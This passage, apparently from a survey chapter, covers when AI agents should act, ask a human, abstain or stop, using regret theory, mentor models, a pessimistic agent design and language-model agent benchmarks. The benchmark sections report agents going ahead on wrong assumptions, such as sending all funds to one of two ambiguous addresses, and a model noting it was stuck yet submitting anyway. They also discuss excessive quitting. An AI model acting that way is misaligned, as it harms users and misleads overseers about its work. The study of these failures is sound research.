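Asking is better than acting when $p$ is above $0.2/21$, or about 1%, and stopping is better than acting when $p$ is above $1/21$, or about 5%. Since asking is always better than stopping here, the 5% threshold matters only when nobody is available to ask. The digit-reading agent in *Learning to Be Cautious* faced a simpler version of this choice, since it could always earn 0.25 by asking for help.

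A wrong estimate of $p$ can easily change the choice.

| True chance of failure | Robot's estimate | Helper available | Robot's choice | Expected value | Best available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.5% | Yes | Act | 0.37 | 0.80 (ask) |
| 0.5% | 3% | Yes | Ask | 0.80 | 0.90 (act) |
| 10% | 3% | No | Act | −1.10 | 0 (stop) |
| 3% | 10% | No | Stop | 0 | 0.37 (act) |

In these examples, the robot loses three to five times as many points when it underestimates the risk as when it overestimates it. When a helper is available, the robot loses at most 0.2 points by asking needlessly, but the loss from acting wrongly grows with the true risk.

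The robot should use its average estimate of $p$ rather than its most likely one. Suppose the chance of failure is 0.1% under nine of its ten reward models and 10% under the tenth. The average is 1.09%, so the robot should ask, even though it would act if it used any one of the first nine models alone.

An alarm alone doesn't justify asking. In the earlier example of a detector for rare events, only 2% of alarms are true. If an unfamiliar step goes wrong half the time, the chance of failure after an alarm is about 1%, so asking and acting are almost equally good.

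An answer is worth more if the robot can reuse it. If the family's reply about the jigsaw also applies to the next nine jigsaws, the penalty for asking is 0.02 points per decision, and asking is worthwhile at any risk above about 0.1%. A robot should therefore ask a lot when it is new to a home and less as it learns.

### Abstaining when losses have no limit

The calculation above used a known loss from failure. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2026) study an agent that faces losses of any size and cannot ask for help. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent meets a situation $x$ and can either *abstain*, which always earns 0, or *commit*, which means following the policy it already has. Committing earns an unknown reward $r(x)$ that is at most 1 but has no lower limit. When the agent abstains, it learns nothing about what committing would have earned.

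The origin represents a fully familiar situation, and committing there earns a positive reward. The distance $\lVert x\rVert$ from the origin measures how unfamiliar a situation is, and the reward changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent's *regret* is the difference between the total reward it would earn by making the better choice in every round and the total it actually earns.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that careless exploration can be infinitely bad. Suppose the distance is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. Let the reward be $r(x)=1-L\lVert x\rVert$. An agent that commits in the first round, whatever it sees, could have earned 0 by abstaining, so

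$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[0-(1-L\lVert x_1\rVert)\big] \;=\; L\,\mathbb{E}\lVert x_1\rVert - 1 \;=\; \infty.$$

The same argument applies to an agent that commits with a fixed probability or abstains for a fixed number of rounds before trying. It requires the average distance to be infinite. If the average is finite, the expected loss in the first round is also finite, though it may be more than the agent can ever recover.

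Their other proof shows that caution can't always help. Suppose every situation lies at distance $T$ from the origin, and a fair coin selects one of two reward functions. Committing earns 1 everywhere under the first and $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ under the second. The agent learns nothing until it commits, so the coin can't affect whether it ever commits.

- If the agent commits at some point, it has a one-half chance of losing $LT-1$ points on the first attempt, so its expected regret is at least $(LT-1)/2$.
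- If it never commits, it has a one-half chance of missing 1 point in each of $T$ rounds, so its expected regret is $T/2$.

With 100 rounds and $L=1$, the expected regret is at least 49.5 either way. It grows in proportion to $T$, so the average per round never falls to zero. (The last line of the printed proof multiplies the smaller of the two losses by a probability that could be zero. The factor is unnecessary, because a weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one.)

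The agent can therefore learn safely only if some situations are just slightly unfamiliar. Liaw and Plaut's algorithm restricts learning to those situations:

1. Draw a ball of radius $\ln T$ around the origin, and abstain outside it. This is the *trusted region*.
2. Divide the ball into small cubes with sides of length $w=T^{-1/(n+2)}$, where $n$ is the number of dimensions.
3. In each cube, record the average reward $\hat\mu$ from the $k$ commitments made there so far.
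4. Abstain in that cube from then on if $\hat\mu+\gamma(k)+L\sqrt n\,w<0$, and otherwise commit.

The noise margin $\gamma(k)$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt k$, and the last term allows for differences within the cube. Inside the ball, the agent is optimistic, because it keeps committing until the evidence rules out a positive reward.

With 10,000 rounds, one dimension and $L=1$, the ball reaches a distance of 9.2 and contains about 400 intervals, each 0.046 wide. A single mistake inside it can't lose the agent much more than 9 points. If the noise's standard deviation and an unspecified constant in the margin are both 1, $\gamma(k)$ is about $6.1/\sqrt k$. In an interval where committing earns −2 on average, the agent commits about ten times, losing about 20 points, before it starts abstaining there. With the doubling distances from the first proof, it abstains at distances of 16 and above, which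 happens in one situation in eight. It would commit at distance 16 only if it had about 9 million rounds ahead of it.

For any fixed distribution of situations, the average regret per round falls to zero as $T$ grows, but it can fall very slowly. If we ignore logarithmic factors and the situations outside the ball, halving the upper bound on average regret takes 8 times as many rounds in one dimension and 4,096 times as many in ten.

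The theory depends on a good measure of distance. If the vision system places a jigsaw piece halfway between a mug and a plate, the piece will wrongly fall well inside the trusted region. The agent also has to know $L$ and the noise level in advance, and abstaining has to be safe, which it isn't on a motorway. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in their model is strictly permanent, because the agent could make up for any loss given enough rounds. The loss of a family heirloom can't be made up, so ten trial breakages would be unacceptable.

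### Learning from a mentor

An agent with a *mentor*, someone who when asked shows what they would do, can learn about disasters without causing any. In Plaut and colleagues' 2024 model, the payoff in each round is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe overall is the product of these payoffs. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see only whether a catastrophe has happened.

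A successful agent meets two conditions as the number of rounds grows. Its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the share of rounds in which it asks falls to zero. To learn anything from past answers, it has to carry them over to similar situations. Plaut and colleagues assume that this works locally. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the payoff of action $a$ in situation $x$, and $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then

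$$\big|\mu(x,\pi^m(x))-\mu(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \le L\lVert x-x'\rVert.$$

Copying what the mentor did in a similar situation therefore costs at most $L$ times the distance between the two.

They prove that this assumption isn't enough. Any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero has a worst case in which it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor never would. They build that case by dividing the numbers from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and tossing a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right there. The wrong action does no harm at the edges of a section and a little in the middle, which satisfies the assumption.

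Suppose there are 10,000 sections, a million rounds, 1,000 questions and $L=1$. The agent asks no questions about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and makes about 450,000 mistakes. Each mistake adds about a 1 in 40,000 chance of catastrophe on average, but together they reduce the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe to about 1 in 77,000.

The coin tosses make the mentor's policy too irregular to learn. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent can meet both conditions when the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough. They measure simplicity by how freely the policies can combine different answers to different inputs. One standard measure is *VC dimension*, which is finite for a class such as "clear everything lighter than some weight" because the answer can switch only once as the weight increases. With finite VC dimension, the guarantee also requires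 that situations don't concentrate too heavily in any small region. Finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter condition, removes that requirement.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, asks the mentor at random in a small share of rounds, and lowers the weight of policies that would have answered differently. In every other round, it picks a policy according to the weights and looks up the nearest past question to which the mentor answered with the same action. If that question is too far away, the agent asks. Random questions limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the cost of each. (Random questions were also hard to beat in CoinRun.)

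This 2024 result covers only the avoidance of catastrophe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that must also earn reward in a world where some actions can't be undone and nobody resets the agent. The paper begins with a problem called *Heaven or Hell*, in which one action leads permanently to high reward and the other to low reward, and the agent can't tell on its own which is which. It can solve the problem by asking the mentor once, but not by being more cautious or calculating more.

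Their measure of regret compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent falls another point behind in nearly every round. Some earlier definitions compare the two only from the agent's current state, so an agent in Hell would count as a success because no action there does any better.

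The proof splits the agent's regret into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor and the loss from choosing worse actions in the states it reaches. Let $\varepsilon_T$ be an upper bound on the total amount by which the agent's payoff falls short of the mentor's in the catastrophe problem. The loss from worse states is at most $T\varepsilon_T$ and the loss from worse actions is at most $\varepsilon_T$, so the regret is at most $(T+1)\varepsilon_T$. Since $\varepsilon_T$ falls to zero, so does the average regret per round.

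The guarantee is weak when situations have many features. Halving the limit on how often the agent asks for help takes 16 times as many rounds in one dimension and about 4 million times as many in ten. The agent also has to measure distances between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect out-of-distribution detector. They say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that an initial set of recorded data would considerably reduce the number of questions.

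### An agent that assumes the worst

The mentor algorithms decide when to ask by measuring distance. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (michaelcohen, 2020) explains a design by Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter in which the agent decides from its own beliefs instead. The agent gives a weight to each of many models of the world. At every step, it takes the most likely models until their weights add up to at least $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1. It values each plan by the worst result that any of these models predicts, and picks the plan with the highest value. It then estimates the reward the mentor would get, and defers to the mentor if that estimate exceeds the chosen plan's worst-case value by more than a random margin.

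Suppose three models have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Clearing the jigsaw is worth +1 under the first two and −20 under the third. With $\beta=0.8$, the agent considers only the first two and values clearing at +1. With $\beta=0.95$, it considers all three and values clearing at −20.

If the true world is among its models, the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and its probability of asking falls to zero. For any event below a chosen level of computational complexity, designers can also set up the models and $\beta$ so that the agent will almost certainly never be the first to cause it. For example, if boxing up a half-finished jigsaw is below that level and the mentor has never done it, the agent almost certainly won't either. Designers only have to limit the complexity of the bad event, without defining it.

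The main objection is that a $\beta$ high enough to be safe may make the agent useless. Rohin Shah wrote in a comment on the post that such an agent might always defer to its mentor. The agent is proven to stop asking eventually, but the proof doesn't limit how long this takes, and a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before it starts to act, so it could easily defer for longer than anyone is willing to use it. michaelcohen shares this doubt, and adds that nobody could run the agent as designed and that a practical approximation might lose the safety guarantees.

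### Whether language-model agents quit

Language-model agents can already stop or ask, so researchers have tested whether they do so at the right time. In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models in 144 scenarios from ToolEmu, where a language model simulates tools such as bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. Each scenario contains a harmless request that omits important information.

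In one example, the user wanted to move all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note, but the note listed two addresses. With standard instructions, the agent sent everything to the first one. When told it could quit, the agent noted the ambiguity but still sent the money. When told it must quit if it lacked information or couldn't rule out harm, it stopped and asked which address to use.

A language model scored safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. With the strict instructions, safety rose by 0.40 on average across the 12 models and helpfulness fell by 0.03. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost 0.10 in helpfulness on average. The six open models gained only 0.15 in safety, and their helpfulness rose slightly. The table shows four of the models.

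| Model | Share of tasks quit | Safety before and after | Helpfulness before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01, 2.22 | 1.05, 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89, 1.87 | 1.16, 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78, 2.11 | 1.96, 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45, 0.41 | 0.78, 0.81 |

The safety gains from quitting are partly automatic, because the scoring rules cover only the tool calls that an agent carries out, so an agent that quits before doing anything should get full marks. If Claude 4 Sonnet had quit a random 72% of tasks at the start and behaved as before in the rest, it would have scored about 2.45, higher than its actual 2.22. Its safety score is therefore no evidence that it chose the right tasks to quit. GPT-5 scored 2.11, compared with 1.93 for random quitting, so it either chose well or took more care in the tasks it continued.

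The small loss of helpfulness is also not very reassuring, because most models scored only about 1 out of 3 to begin with and their scores couldn't fall much further. Every scenario had a gap, so the study couldn't show how often the same instructions make an agent abandon an ordinary request. Qwen3-32B judged the results and simulated the tools, and it was also one of the models under test. Still, adding a paragraph of instructions takes almost no effort, and for the models that respond to it, quitting does prevent some harmful actions.

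### Whether they know when to ask

Quitting is unnecessary when one question would let the agent finish. In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents ask the right questions. They took 150 programming tasks and 150 database tasks and removed or obscured three to five facts in each, such as what counts as a "quick pit stop" in a table of motor-racing results. The agent could ask a simulated human, which supplied the missing fact if the question was about one of these gaps and otherwise replied that it was irrelevant.

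Most of the gaps came to light only as the agent worked. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to ask its questions on database tasks without looking at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. The next table gives results for four leading models of early 2026. A model passed a task if at least one of three attempts succeeded. (The running text of the paper gives slightly different figures for some pass rates.)

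| Tasks and model | Passed with all the facts | Passed when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that were relevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 14% | 55% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% | 54% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 59% | 36% |
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% | 54% |
| Programming: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67% | 2% | 24% | 57% |
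| Programming: GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% | 52% |
| Programming: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 5% | 36% | 48% |
| Programming: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% | 26% |

The models failed in different ways. The GPT models rarely asked and usually went ahead on a wrong assumption. Claude more often recorded in its reasoning that it was stuck. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, Claude recorded this and then submitted an answer anyway. An agent can therefore detect a problem and still choose the wrong response, so designers need to test detection and the choice of response separately.

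Trinh and colleagues also trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It received 0.3 for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a new question raises the expected total reward if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked about more gaps, asked fewer irrelevant questions and passed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on programming tasks, and vice versa. The test sets had only 30 tasks each, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

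This reward is itself a proxy. It covers only gaps that somebody inserted, and an agent that asked about a real danger missing from the list would lose 0.1. The gaps also made it impossible to finish the task correctly, whereas nothing stops the robot from putting all 300 pieces of a jigsaw in the cupboard. Training on gaps that block progress may not teach an agent to ask in situations like the jigsaw.

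### The costs of too much caution

Unnecessary caution loses a lot of reward because most situations are ordinary. At 1,000 tables with a 0.1% chance of failure each, the robot in the decision rule would score 979 points by always acting, 800 by always asking and zero by always stopping. An agent that stops also doesn't find out whether it needed to, so it can stay cautious indefinitely.

Too many questions can make the answers worse. If the helper is wrong with probability $q$, asking is worth $0.8-21q$, which is less than the value of stopping once $q$ passes 3.8%. A person who gets hundreds of pointless questions a day may start to approve everything without looking. Asking then provides no protection and is worth 0.2 points less than acting.

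Designers can check for this by counting how often the helper changes the robot's planned action. Under the decision rule, requests are worthwhile only if the helper prevents a failure in at least about 1% of them. A much lower rate suggests that the robot asks too often or that the helper has stopped paying attention. To tell which, designers can include a few requests where they know the robot's plan is wrong and see whether the helper objects.

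The robot should also ask for help at a random sample of steps where no alarm went off. If an attentive helper stops a failure at more than about 1% of those steps, the robot is not asking often enough.
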